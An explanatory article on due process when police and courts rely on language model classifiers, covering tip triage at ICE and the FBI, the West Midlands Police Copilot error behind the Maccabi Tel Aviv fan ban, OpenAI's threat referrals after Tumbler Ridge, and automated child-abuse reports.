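# Due process when police and courts rely on language model classifiers

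## What is a language model classifier, and what process is due to a suspect?

A language model classifier is a large language model that an organisation uses to categorise, score or rank texts. A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that predicts which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. An organisation can ask a model whether a text is urgent, and can repeat the question for thousands of texts a day. Police and prosecutors receive far more text than their staff can read promptly, such as tips from the public, abuse reports from internet companies, threats and the contents of phones. Some have begun to use language models for the first sort, known as triage.

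In American constitutional law, due process means that the government may not take a person's life, liberty or property without fair procedure. European law has a closely related right to a fair trial. Both developed around decisions that the affected person can see, such as an arrest or a verdict. A classifier usually runs well before any such decision, on a text that the suspect has not read, and the suspect may never learn that it ran.

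### One tip, from web form to queue

In an invented case, a woman fills in a police force's online tip form late on a Tuesday: "The boy upstairs told my son he is going to light up the gym on Friday. He has been carrying a long black bag around all week. It might be nothing." Nobody at the force knows yet that the boy is doing the lighting for a school dance and that the bag holds a tripod.

Software joins her text to a prompt, the written instructions for the model. The prompt might describe the text as a tip from the public, limit the answer to one of four categories (urgent threat, possible crime, welfare concern, no police matter), and define "urgent threat" as a danger to life within seven days. Whoever wrote the prompt, at the police force or its supplier, in effect wrote a policy. Choosing thirty days instead of seven, or danger of injury instead of danger to life, would raise the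 priority of some tips and lower that of others.

The model processes the prompt and the tip as one stretch of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. With a prompt like this one, nearly all of the probability should fall on the four category names, and the software can block any other answer. If "urgent threat" is the most likely answer, some set-ups will always choose it. Others draw an answer at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same tip can get a different label on a second run. The program computes the label from billions of numerical weights, without looking up a rule about gyms or bags, and nobody can yet work out the full reason for a label by examining those weights.

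Ordinary code then sorts the tips by label. Tips labeled "urgent threat" go to a queue that an officer reads within the hour, and those labeled "possible crime" wait for the next working day. Those labeled "no police matter" may go to a folder that nobody opens. A person will therefore look at the boy's case before anything happens to him, which is a real safeguard. But if a tip about a real attack ends up in the unopened folder, nobody will review it and correct the label.

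Some classifiers produce a number instead of a category, and someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which a tip goes to the urgent queue. A lower threshold sends officers more real threats and more false alarms. If the night shift can read forty tips and the force sets the threshold to yield forty, the cutoff for "urgent" depends on staffing. The score may be the probability that the model gave to the words "urgent threat", which officers can treat as the real chance of danger only if someone has checked past scores against what happened. Or the prompt may have asked for a rating from one to ten, in which case the model generates an "8" as text, like the rest of its output.

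A summary is an even looser form of classification. Suppose a model writes a two-line summary for a busy officer, who never opens the original. If the summary begins "Youth plans to attack gym on Friday", the model has classified the text even though it names no category.

An older kind of classifier starts from labelled cases. Engineers collect thousands of past tips, people mark each one urgent or not, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs match the marks. A prompted classifier needs none of this. It is a general model plus a paragraph of instructions, and it can be running by the afternoon. That is much of its appeal to a force with a backlog and no engineers. But the labelled pile also did a second job, because engineers hold part of it back to measure how often the program errs. A force that only writes a prompt can skip the measuring without noticing that it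 has skipped anything. (There are hybrids: a supplier can train a language model further on labelled cases, and a careful force can label a few hundred tips simply to test its prompt.)

*AI, Due Process, and Scientific Evidence* (Garrett, 2025), a lecture by a law professor at Duke University, distinguishes properties that people tend to confuse. A model is interpretable if people can understand how it calculates its results, including which factors it uses and how it combines them. It is explainable if someone can give an account of the result afterwards, and transparent if others get the training data and code to test it. A commercial language model is usually neither interpretable nor transparent. Explanations are easy to get, because the prompt can ask for a sentence of reasons with every label. But the model generates that sentence in the same way as the label, and the sentence may not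 describe the calculation that produced the label.

### Counting the mistakes

The boy's tip is a false positive, a harmless case that the classifier flagged. The false positive rate is the share of all harmless cases that the classifier flags. A real plan that is left in the unopened folder is a false negative, and the false negative rate is the share of all genuine cases that the classifier misses. Moving the threshold usually lowers one rate and raises the other.

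An officer on the boy's doorstep should be asking how likely a flagged tip is to be genuine, which neither rate measures. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are genuine. It is easy to confuse with the false positive rate. "Only two per cent of harmless tips get flagged" sounds like "only two per cent of flagged tips are harmless", but the first can be true even when most flagged tips are harmless.

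The gap between the two statements comes from the base rate, the share of genuine cases among all the cases examined. Real plans to attack a school make up a tiny share of what reaches a tip line, so even a small false positive rate can fill the urgent queue with false alarms. Precision also changes with the base rate, so a tool that does reasonably well on threats a school has already screened may do badly on raw tips from the public, even with the same model and prompt.

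All of these measures require knowing which tips were genuine. Officers often find this out when they follow up a tip, but usually nobody finds out about the tips that were never opened. A force that keeps records can therefore count its false alarms, but it can mostly only guess which genuine tips it missed.

### Notice, a hearing and a neutral decision-maker

Garrett begins with the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank*, which held that due process requires at least notice and an opportunity to be heard. Notice means telling people what the government intends to do to them, and on what grounds, early enough for them to respond. The hearing is their chance to respond with their own evidence and arguments. Lawyers add a third requirement, a neutral decision-maker, meaning someone with no stake in the result. Notice comes first because a person who does not know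 about a decision cannot ask for a hearing on it.

How much procedure a person is due depends on the setting, and the standard test comes from a dispute about disability benefits. In 1972 a state agency sent a disabled worker named Eldridge a questionnaire, gathered reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that it thought his disability had ended. He wrote back to disagree, but his benefits stopped anyway. He sued, arguing that he should have had a hearing before the payments stopped, not only afterwards. Two lower courts agreed with him, but the Supreme Court reversed.

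Writing for the Court, Justice Lewis Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, repeated that people must have a chance to be heard "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner", and then set out three factors for deciding what that requires:

1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedures will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
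3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that those safeguards would cost.

This test looks promising for people worried about classifiers because the risk of error is one of its factors. A suspect could present evidence of the tool's precision to a judge and ask for an inexpensive safeguard, such as a rule that an officer must read the original tip before police knock on a door.

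The Supreme Court declined to apply the *Mathews* test to state rules of criminal procedure. Teofilo Medina was accused of three murders in California. His lawyer doubted that he was mentally competent to stand trial, the experts disagreed, and California law required Medina to prove that he was incompetent. He asked the Court to judge that law under *Mathews*. In *Medina v. California*, Justice Anthony Kennedy (1992) refused. He wrote that a state's procedural rule stands unless it offends a principle of justice "so rooted in the traditions and conscience of our people" that it ranks as fundamental. He reasoned in part that crime is mainly the business of the states, that the Bill of Rights already contains specific guarantees for criminal cases, which leaves due process a limited role beyond them, and that the Court had first devised the *Mathews* test for administrative law.

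This test is much harder for a defendant to meet, and perhaps hardest where the technology is new. Kennedy went back to eighteenth-century English cases, found no settled tradition about who must prove incompetence, and upheld California's rule. There is likewise no eighteenth-century practice on software that ranks tips. Kennedy also considered whether the rule was fundamentally unfair in operation. Justice Harry Blackmun, in dissent, thought this step amounted to the balancing that the majority had just rejected.

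Two other justices agreed with the result but rejected the reasoning. O'Connor (1992) wrote for both in *Teofilo Medina Jr. v. California* that *Mathews* remained a useful guide in criminal cases. She listed the government's superior access to evidence as one consideration, and it fits a police classifier fairly well. She also observed that *Mathews* had dealt with modern administrative procedures, which had no historical practice to consult, and that the same was true of the then-new federal sentencing guidelines. A defence lawyer could make the same argument about automated triage. It is a good argument, but only two of the nine justices supported the reasoning behind it.

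*Medina* has limits. In *Nelson v. Colorado* (2017), Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg applied *Mathews* instead to people who wanted their money back from the state after courts had thrown out their convictions. According to *Guilty Enough*, a commentary on the case in the George Washington Law Review, she did so because the dispute concerned property the state still held, with no prospect of another prosecution, rather than the criminal process itself. Justia's guide to the case law, *Procedural Due Process Civil*, therefore treats whether a case is criminal or civil as a threshold question.

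Sorting tips does not fall clearly on either side of that line. A defence lawyer might call it office administration and ask the court to apply *Mathews*. Even then, due process protects life, liberty and property, and a place in a queue deprives no one of these. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the police had circulated a flyer naming a man as an active shoplifter, and the Supreme Court held that damage to his reputation alone did not trigger the Due Process Clause. A label that only the police can see would seem to give a suspect a weaker claim than the flyer did.

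Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights is the nearest equivalent to due process in the United Kingdom and other Council of Europe states. British courts apply it through the Human Rights Act 1998. It entitles anyone facing a criminal charge to a fair and public hearing, within a reasonable time, before an independent and impartial tribunal. It also guarantees the presumption of innocence and minimum rights including prompt and detailed notice of the accusation, time and facilities to prepare a defence, and the chance to examine prosecution witnesses. The European Court of Human Rights interprets "charge" broadly, so the right can begin once official suspicion has substantially affected a person's situation, which a tip waiting in a queue normally would not do.

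### From tip to sentence

Suppose nobody calls the school and the boy's case continues. He has almost no procedural protection at the tip stage. Police can read and rank a tip without a judge's permission or any particular level of suspicion, and nobody has to tell him about it.

American law first requires the police to have a reason when they want to search the boy's home. The Fourth Amendment, reprinted in the Bill of Rights Institute's *Handout B Due Process Amendments*, allows a warrant only if it is based on probable cause, backed by an oath, and limited to a particular place and particular things. A judge must approve the warrant but hears only from the police. An arrest also requires probable cause, but officers can often make one without a warrant and go before a judge afterwards. In England and Wales, an officer who arrests without a warrant needs reasonable grounds for suspicion.

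A person who is charged receives formal notice. For serious federal crimes, the Fifth Amendment also provides for a grand jury, which normally hears only the prosecution's side. Protection is strongest at trial, where most of the familiar rights apply. Carroll Community College's *Protecting Your Rights* summarises those in the Sixth Amendment: an impartial jury, information about the charges, the chance to confront witnesses, and a lawyer. The prosecution must also prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Protection is slightly weaker at sentencing. The defendant still has a lawyer and may address the judge, but the rules of evidence are looser, and the judge can consider material that no jury heard.

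Much classification happens early in a case, and the label is usually used only as a lead, meaning information that directs an investigation but isn't offered in court. The great majority of American convictions come from guilty pleas, and even if there is a trial, the prosecution can rely on what officers found in a search without mentioning what prompted it. The defence is also poorly placed to find out. *Digital Evidence Generated by Consumer Products* (2024), a book chapter written from the defence's point of view, points out that American defendants must typically use court orders or subpoenas to get information from third parties, and that lawyers and judges generally understand both as ways to obtain evidence for trial, not to investigate beforehand.

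There are sensible reasons to give suspects little process in the early stages, when a detective is acting on a hunch. A tip has not yet harmed its subject, police have always acted on hunches, a hearing before every phone call would be absurd, and some later stage should catch a mistake. This argument works less well for software that applies the same mistaken hunch to every tip on the system. It also depends on the later stages taking a fresh look, which an officer who has read the words "urgent threat" before arriving at the door may not do.

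### Citron's "technological due process"

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It is central to Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008), the first full statement of the due process problem for automated decisions. Citron wrote about American administrative agencies, which by then were using software to cut off benefits, find parents who owed child support and keep people off aeroplanes. She cites earlier work, including Daniel Steinbock's 2005 article on data matching and due process, but a comment from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center rightly called her article "the opening chapter to an important new field of legal study".

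Citron's main example is Colorado's benefits system. Between 2004 and 2007, programmers built more than nine hundred incorrect rules into it, and the system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast and cervical cancer because of income limits that were not in any law. Citron argues that such software makes policy and decides individual cases in a single step, without the public consultation that policy requires or the procedural protection that individual decisions require. A prompt that defines "urgent threat" also combines policy and individual decisions, much as this software does, without those safeguards.

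She then finds that automated systems damage each element of due process. Many systems keep no record of the facts and rules behind a decision, so the agency cannot give notice of its reasons. Hearings are less fair because hearing officers tend to assume that the computer is right. This also undermines neutrality, because the law disqualifies adjudicators for personal connections, such as money at stake, but not for trusting computers.

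Citron's most original point is that a court applying *Mathews* to a single case counts the full cost of an expert review of software but only a small part of its benefit. Suppose someone who has lost benefits wants an expert to examine the software. The review is expensive, and a court that weighs its cost against one person's benefits will probably refuse. But once an expert has found a flaw and programmers have fixed it, every later case gains at almost no extra cost. Ordinary hearings, such as the full hearings nine suspended students wanted in *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), are different because the school system would have had to pay for another one at every future suspension. Citron wants courts to weigh the fixed cost of expert review against the errors it would prevent across all cases.

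In a state criminal case, *Medina* keeps the defendant from invoking *Mathews*, so a repaired *Mathews* test would be of little use to him. The reasoning behind the repair still bears on what a legislature or a police force should pay for. It also applies to language models, except that some of the cost recurs. A better prompt applies to every later tip, but a sentence added to fix the case of the boy with the tripod may change the labels on other tips that nobody was checking, and the supplier may replace the model next month. Each change requires new testing.

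Citron discusses criminal investigation only briefly. She warns that crude data mining for terrorists produces false positives that could lead to baseless and stigmatising investigations. Such errors tend to persist, she explains, because officials will study and repair the algorithm if a terrorist gets onto a plane, but probably not if it flags a four-year-old. Police triage creates the same incentive. One missed school attack will bring an inquiry, while a hundred needless visits to teenagers may bring none. A force that corrects only its misses will gradually flag more and more people.

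Her remedies include training officials about automation bias, requiring them to explain in writing how much they relied on the computer, and testing software on invented cases with known answers, both before launch and whenever the policy changes. These remedies suit a prompted classifier reasonably well. Her view that agencies should not automate decisions that call for discretion is harder to apply. In 2008 software could only apply fixed rules, so it largely could not make such decisions. A language model will accept a phrase like "credible threat" and return an answer, so only law or policy can now keep these judgements with people.

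The other difficulty is with her central remedy for bad notice, an audit trail that should record the actual rules behind every small decision the system makes. A language model has no such rules, but a police force can still keep the tip, the exact prompt, the version of the model, its settings, the label, and the name of the officer who read it. With that record and continued access to the same model, an expert could run the boy's tip a hundred times, change "light up the gym" to "do the lights in the gym", and count how often it still came back as urgent.

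## How do police use language models to sort tips and judge threats?

### The ICE tip line

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) runs a tip line much like the one in the invented case. The public and other police agencies use it to report undocumented immigrants whom they suspect of crimes such as terrorism, gang activity and sex trafficking. The government announced extra staff and resources for the tip line in June 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS revamps ICE tip line*. ICE had started running its web tips through a language model a month earlier.

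Public knowledge of how police use language models to sort tips and judge threats comes mainly from *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) entry in a federal inventory of AI tools. The entry describes a tool from the data company Palantir that went into use on 2 May 2025 at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a DHS agency. For each web tip, a large language model writes a short summary, which DHS calls a "BLUF" (bottom line up front), and recommends a case category from a fixed list belonging to Homeland Security Investigations, ICE's criminal investigation arm. DHS expects staff to reach the urgent categories sooner, and analysts to know roughly what a tip is about before reading the details.

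The fixed list keeps the model from inventing a category. But if every item is a type of crime, the model has to assign a crime even to a tip that describes a grudge between neighbours. The entry doesn't make clear whether the list includes an option such as "no offence".

The summary is always in English, whatever language the tip is in. Analysts can click a button to translate the fuller account of the alleged violation. An analyst who cannot read Vietnamese therefore first reads a model's English summary of a Vietnamese tip, can check it only by requesting a translation, and has little reason to do so if the summary sounds plausible.

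DHS says Palantir's tool uses commercial models that their makers trained on "public domain data" and that were not trained further on ICE's tips, so the tool is a prompted classifier. DHS does not give an error rate, describe any test, or report how often analysts reject the recommended category. ICE or Palantir may well have run tests, but a person named in a tip has no published accuracy figure to cite.

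Gaps like this are common in the inventory. Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, found that the risk management fields were more than 80 per cent empty across all the department's entries. DHS also labels the tip tool "not high-impact", which exempts it from the stricter federal safeguards. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that government auditors judged most agencies' earlier inventories incomplete or inaccurate.

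### The FBI's lead value

The FBI has used software to score tips for longer than ICE has, but it has disclosed less about its software. The Department of Justice calls the tool "Complaint Lead Value Probability" in an undated inventory. The tool scores tips in the FBI's Threat Intake Processing System, and the highest-scoring tips go to the front of a queue for human review.

The score is meant to predict whether a tip has "lead value", according to a 2023 version of the inventory quoted in FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips*. A tip has lead value if, for example, FBI staff would refer it to a partner agency or open an entry in Guardian, the bureau's system for tracking threats, or if it contains a threat to life. The first two criteria depend on what staff do with a tip, not on how dangerous the threat is. The Department of Justice says the training data came from the agency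 itself. If those data are old tips marked with what staff did about them, which seems likely, then the tool mostly predicts how the FBI would have handled a tip in the past. If examiners used to dismiss threats from jealous ex-husbands, the tool would learn to put those threats at the back of the queue, and would be counted as accurate for doing so when measured against the examiners' past decisions.

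Jacqueline Maguire, a senior FBI official, has said that a human still assesses every tip, so a low score on a phone call or electronic tip should only delay its review, though delay can be fatal when the threat is real. But according to the 2023 inventory, the FBI receives so many social media posts that it forwards to examiners only those scoring above a threshold. No examiner sees the rest, so Maguire's statement is true only if those posts don't count as tips.

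In a September 2019 email that FedScoop obtained through a records request, an FBI computer specialist discussed two tips that "would have been closed in the new workflow". These look like false negatives. The specialist warned colleagues not to expect the algorithm to catch everything and predicted more such cases once it went live. The email can't be used to estimate a false negative rate, because the specialist said the sample was very small and the FBI blacked out the label on the two tips, along with a section on "scores". Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told FedScoop that the public needs to know whether such a tool consistently moves tips about certain types of people to the front. The FBI declined to answer FedScoop's questions.

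In May 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, described a larger system in an op-ed. The Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026) reports that AI tools now transcribe calls to the bureau's threat centre, draft a summary and compare the call with other open threats, and that every tip receives a lead value. Patel also wrote that AI had no role at the FBI when he arrived, but the 2019 email suggests otherwise, since it describes the scoring algorithms as "up and running" on FBI servers.

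He credits AI triage with stopping a massacre at a school in North Carolina. That may be true, but it is hard to judge without knowing where the tip would have been in the queue without AI. A caller who describes a planned school shooting is likely to get an examiner's attention even without a score.

The department says ICE does all of its sorting with a language model. The FBI's lead value probably comes from an older technique. It was running in 2019, years before agencies could buy today's chatbots, and the FBI trained it on its own data, as engineers do with a conventional classifier. However, the inventory lists the technique as "n/a", and the FBI could have replaced the software since 2019. The new call summaries almost certainly come from a language model, because little else can write usable summaries of unscripted speech, but Kash Patel named no model or supplier.

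The combination of summary and score deserves more attention than either part. In 2023 the FBI calculated the score for a phone call from a synopsis of the call. If a language model now drafts the synopsis, and the score still depends on it, a mistake in the synopsis will carry over into the score. Suppose the tip about the boy with the tripod came in by phone and a model summarised it as "youth plans to attack gym". That summary would probably lead to a high score. The examiner would then see an alarming summary beside a high score, and might take them for two separate signs of danger when a single misreading produced both.

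### The football match that never took place

British forces also use AI to sort calls. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), an announcement from a committee of MPs, mentions the triage of non-emergency calls but does not specify the kind of AI. In the British case with the best public record, officers at West Midlands Police judged a threat themselves, using some information from a chatbot, so the chatbot was not a language model classifier in the strict sense. But inspectors and MPs obtained the letters, reports and recordings behind the judgement, and could trace false statements from the chatbot into an official decision.

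On 6 November 2025 the Birmingham club Aston Villa was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli team. Birmingham City Council took advice on the match from its Safety Advisory Group, a panel on which the police had the most influence. The police had real cause for concern because, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), they had intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. But the force came to favour banning the visiting fans because of what it believed about the disorder in Amsterdam a year earlier, when Maccabi played Ajax.

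The order of events decides what the chatbot can and cannot have caused:

- On 7 October officers briefed the advisory group in person.
- On 10 October the police commander in overall charge sent the group's chair a letter about Amsterdam, parts of which were false.
- On 16 October, after another spoken briefing, the group decided that no Maccabi fans should attend.
- On 24 October, after heavy public criticism, the group met to consider the matter afresh and received a long written report from the police.

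The written report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the then chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary, traces the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Someone at the force described the claim to inspectors as "an AI hallucination", the usual term for a false statement that a model generates as fluently as a true one.

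The invented match first reached the advisory group eight days after the group had decided on the ban, so it did not cause the ban and at most helped to keep it in place. Much of the press coverage blurred this distinction, and Cooke complained that some reports had conflated parts of the evidence.

The committee saw confidential evidence that an earlier Copilot query had also produced some of the key claims about Amsterdam, and that some of this material was in the letter of 10 October, six days before the ban. The committee did not identify the source of each sentence. The letter made doubtful claims, including that "people were thrown into the river" and that the disorder was aimed at Muslim communities. Dutch police told the inspectors that one person had ended up in a canal, and that he was a Maccabi supporter.

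The false AI-generated claims probably contributed to the ban, though nobody can say how much. The spoken briefing on 16 October left them out, but Cooke thought the commanders would still have had them in mind when choosing what to recommend, and the committee found that the police recommendation was the main reason for the decision. The force may well have recommended a ban without the claims.

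The force also made many mistakes without a chatbot. The written report gave the number of Dutch officers deployed in Amsterdam as 5,000. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had deployed 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a different match, in Paris. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, later called the figure a "professional assumption". The officer who spoke to the Dutch police threw away his handwritten notes. Cooke blamed confirmation bias, the habit of accepting whatever fits a view already formed, and the MPs agreed. On this account, the officers failed to check Copilot's claims because the claims suited the case they were making, rather than out of deference to a computer. They would probably have checked a false report that Maccabi fans had behaved perfectly in London.

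It took months to find out where the match came from. On 1 December Guildford told the committee that the error came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he said that the force did not use AI and blamed a Google search. On 12 January he wrote to correct himself. The committee concluded that he had not deliberately misled it. The use of Copilot was unauthorised, and people inside the force had disclosed it by 6 January, but nobody had told him. AP's *UK government urges police official to quit* reported that the Home Secretary then told Parliament that Guildford "no longer has my confidence". He stepped down that month.

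In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a member of staff. The IOPC alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation may end without disciplinary proceedings.

The false match looked ordinary, which is worrying for anyone who has to answer a police assessment. Once somebody had copied it into the report, nothing set it apart from real intelligence. Guildford ran the force, and he still got the answer wrong twice when MPs asked him directly about AI. A defence lawyer with a client's file would not know to ask about it. In this case, the Dutch police could contradict the force in public and a national newspaper took an interest, but a false line about one teenager in a tip file will rarely get such scrutiny.

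The inspectorate's final report came out in September 2026. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), it recommends that chief constables put quality checks around any intelligence that staff produce with AI. It also recommends that members of safety advisory groups declare where they have used AI and have a person verify the output. A declaration takes little effort and would have helped here. West Midlands Police has gone further and barred AI from similar intelligence work, but the original search was already unauthorised, so another ban might not have stopped it.

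### When a chatbot company finds the threat

AI companies now also produce tips. Their software scans users' conversations for signs of danger, and employees decide whether to tell the police. American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, but they have largely set their own thresholds for reporting threats of violence.

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, writes that automated systems at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had flagged her conversations describing scenarios of gun violence. OpenAI's vice president for global policy told Canada's AI minister in a letter that human reviewers then considered both banning her account and reporting her to the police (O'Leary, 2026). They banned the account in June 2025,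 eight months before the killings, but did not report her.

The company's test at the time, as 1News (2026) reported, was whether a case involved "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI said it had found no credible or imminent planning. Not everyone there agreed, if the Wall Street Journal is right. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* relays the newspaper's account that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to contact the police. (Edelson is a law firm that sues technology companies, so it has an interest in how this story sounds.)

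The reviewers may have applied the test correctly. An attack eight months away is not imminent in any ordinary sense, and reviewers who follow a rule that requires imminence will miss people whose plans form slowly. The software flagged the account, and the false negative occurred when people reviewed it under a written rule. OpenAI has not disclosed whether that software was a language model.

The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar away either. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found her second account only after the police had released her name.

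In his letter of 26 February 2026, O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help with hard cases. The criteria for a referral are also more flexible, because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, the means or the timing. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today.

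It is less clear when the change took effect. The letter says that OpenAI began work with the experts "several months ago", which could mean before the shooting. Global News asked for the exact date and reported no answer. The date matters because if OpenAI had relaxed its test before the shooting, it could have reviewed the accounts it had cleared under the old one. In March the minister, Evan Solomon, said that OpenAI would now do this, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reported that an OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm it. By April Canada's AI safety institute had access to the company's protocols and was preparing a report, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

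### Missed threats and wrong referrals

OpenAI would report Van Rootselaar today, but that is only partly reassuring, because it would also have reported her under a rule that covered every user who mentioned a gun. Judging the new criteria also requires knowing how many other people OpenAI would report to the police under them, and O'Leary gave no number.

Even with a very low false positive rate, most referrals to police can be wrong when attackers are rare. In an invented example, a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. The software and the reviewers together catch 90 of them and wrongly report one in every 10,000 harmless users, a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent. Police then receive about 10,000 wrong referrals alongside the 90 correct ones, so precision, the share of referrals that are correct, is below one per cent. For every real attacker, about 111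 harmless people are reported, such as users who were writing a thriller, venting about a boss or in distress.

Whether this is worth it depends on the stakes on each side. Let p be the chance that a person whom the company reports is really planning an attack, M the harm that a report prevents when the person is, and W the harm that a report does when the person is not. Reporting does more good than harm when

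p × M > (1 − p) × W

With the figures above, M has to be more than about 111 times as large as W.

That threshold is easier to meet than it looks if a wrong referral leads only to a phone call and some awkwardness, since saving eight lives would justify many such referrals. But W can be much larger. Armed officers may arrive at the home of somebody in a mental health crisis, and such visits sometimes end badly. The police may also keep a record that affects the next encounter. Reporting can harm people who are never reported, too. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI wants ChatGPT to calm users in distress and direct them to local help, but users who expect a visit from the police may stop telling it anything. M should also be reduced, because a report prevents an attack only if the police then act effectively, perhaps many months in advance.

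Human review ought to raise p before anyone calls the police. In *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), OpenAI justifies this review by acknowledging that automated systems can pick up signals of concern without fully capturing intent. But reviewers need details to judge intent, and a target, a weapon and a date are much of what distinguishes a plan from a story or an expression of rage. Criteria that no longer require these details will catch more people like Van Rootselaar, but also more people who sound like her but aren't planning violence.

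In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, a response to the shooting, the Canadian law professor Geist (2026) favours openness about how companies handle such cases over a push for more reports to the police. Openness would not have alerted anyone in Tumbler Ridge, but it would let outsiders estimate p, and without p neither side can show that the threshold is in the right place. The useful figures would be how many users a company reports on its own initiative and what the police find when they follow up. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026, but in those cases officials approached the company.

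Political pressure so far has mainly pushed companies to report more users to police. After Tumbler Ridge, ministers summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa and threatened regulation, and within days the company had promised to strengthen its referrals. People who are wrongly reported don't get comparable political attention, and they have good reason not to seek it. Citron described the same one-sided incentive in software used to search for terrorists.

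OpenAI lets users appeal enforcement decisions such as bans. A banned user finds out at the next login attempt, but nothing similar alerts a user who has been reported to the police. Winning an appeal against the ban would not remove the user's name from a police file.

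## Can an abuse report flagged by software justify a search?

American law requires internet companies to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearinghouse that passes reports to the police. The law does not require companies to look for the material, but some of the largest use software to do so, and they report some files that no one at the company has viewed. American courts disagree about whether a detective may open such a file without a warrant. The answer depends partly on how the software identified the file.

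### From an upload to a detective's desk

In 2020 Stephen Johnson saved more than two hundred abuse videos to his Google Drive account. Google's software flagged some of the files that October, according to the appeals judge Pan (2026) in *United States v. Johnson*. It sent nineteen reports, known as CyberTips, to NCMEC, with a note that no Google employee had viewed the files. NCMEC's computers ran preliminary checks and forwarded everything, again without human input, to a regional task force on internet crimes against children in northern Virginia, which referred the case to the police in Washington, DC. In December Detective Thomas Sullivan opened three or four of the roughly 220 videos. Pan mentions nobody who had watched them before Sullivan.

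Johnson's reports came with his email address and account details. Sometimes police have to work from an internet address, which identifies a connection but not the person using it. In *United States v. Lowers*, described by the appeals judge Thacker (2026), Google reported 156 files in September 2019. A NCMEC employee placed the internet address in Bedford County, Virginia, where the sheriff's office left the report untouched for about half a year. The address actually belonged to a home in Chesapeake. Police there searched the house of a couple with two children, aged 8 and 13, seized ten devices and found nothing. The couple's adult son, who had moved to North Carolina, later confessed to downloading abuse material at their house. Google had flagged the files correctly, but police first searched the computers of family members who were not responsible for them.

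### What the reports are worth

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, with 61.8 million images, videos and other files, according to its *The Work Never Stops* (2026). The release gives no figure for the share that police can act on, but at minimum, about one report in twenty was not actionable. Amazon AI Services alone sent 1.1 million reports that contained "no actionable information", nearly three quarters of all the reports that NCMEC linked to generative AI. Another 133,000 AI-linked reports lacked enough detail to tell how anyone had used the technology, though police may still have been able to pursue some of them.

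*Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026) reported that state officials testified at the 2026 trial that many of Meta's tips about child sexual abuse material (CSAM) were "trash". Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, replied in March that federal reporting law was to blame for the large number of tips. The officials were testifying for the state that was suing Meta, and Sinha was defending his employer. "Trash" could mean that a tip was wrong because the picture was lawful, or that it was right but useless because nothing in it led to a suspect.

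Sinha has a point about the law, which requires companies to report any "apparent" violation. Thacker reads that word to include images that may turn out not to be abuse material. A company that knowingly fails to report can be fined, while the law shields much over-reporting from lawsuits. But no law tells Meta where to set the threshold on its own software, so the company cannot blame Congress for every useless tip. A large number of reports also doesn't show that a platform is safe. Brian Levine, who directs a university cybersecurity institute, told the same jury that children were "being recommended to groomers" on Meta's platforms, according to MLex.

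### A match and a guess

The software that flagged Johnson's videos compares uploads with files that people have already judged. A trained reviewer at Google looks at an image and, if it shows abuse, gives it a category. A program then converts the file into a hash, a short string of characters (32 in the common MD5 format) calculated from all of the file's data. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so a new upload whose hash is already on Google's list is almost certainly an exact copy of the file that the reviewer saw.

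Companies can also match files more loosely. Google's tool for videos flags a file if any part of it matches part of a known video, and it tolerates slight modifications. Without that tolerance, an offender could defeat the tool by trimming a second off a clip. But the reviewer may never have seen the rest of the flagged video.

A classifier estimates how likely it is that a new image shows abuse, rather than checking it against a list of known files. If a parent photographs a toddler's rash for the doctor, a tool that looks for exact copies won't flag the photo, but a classifier may. NCMEC received 1.4 million reports of online enticement in 2025, up 156 per cent in a year. New conversations aren't on a list either, so software that searches chats for adults grooming children has to judge the words, a task well suited to a language model classifier.

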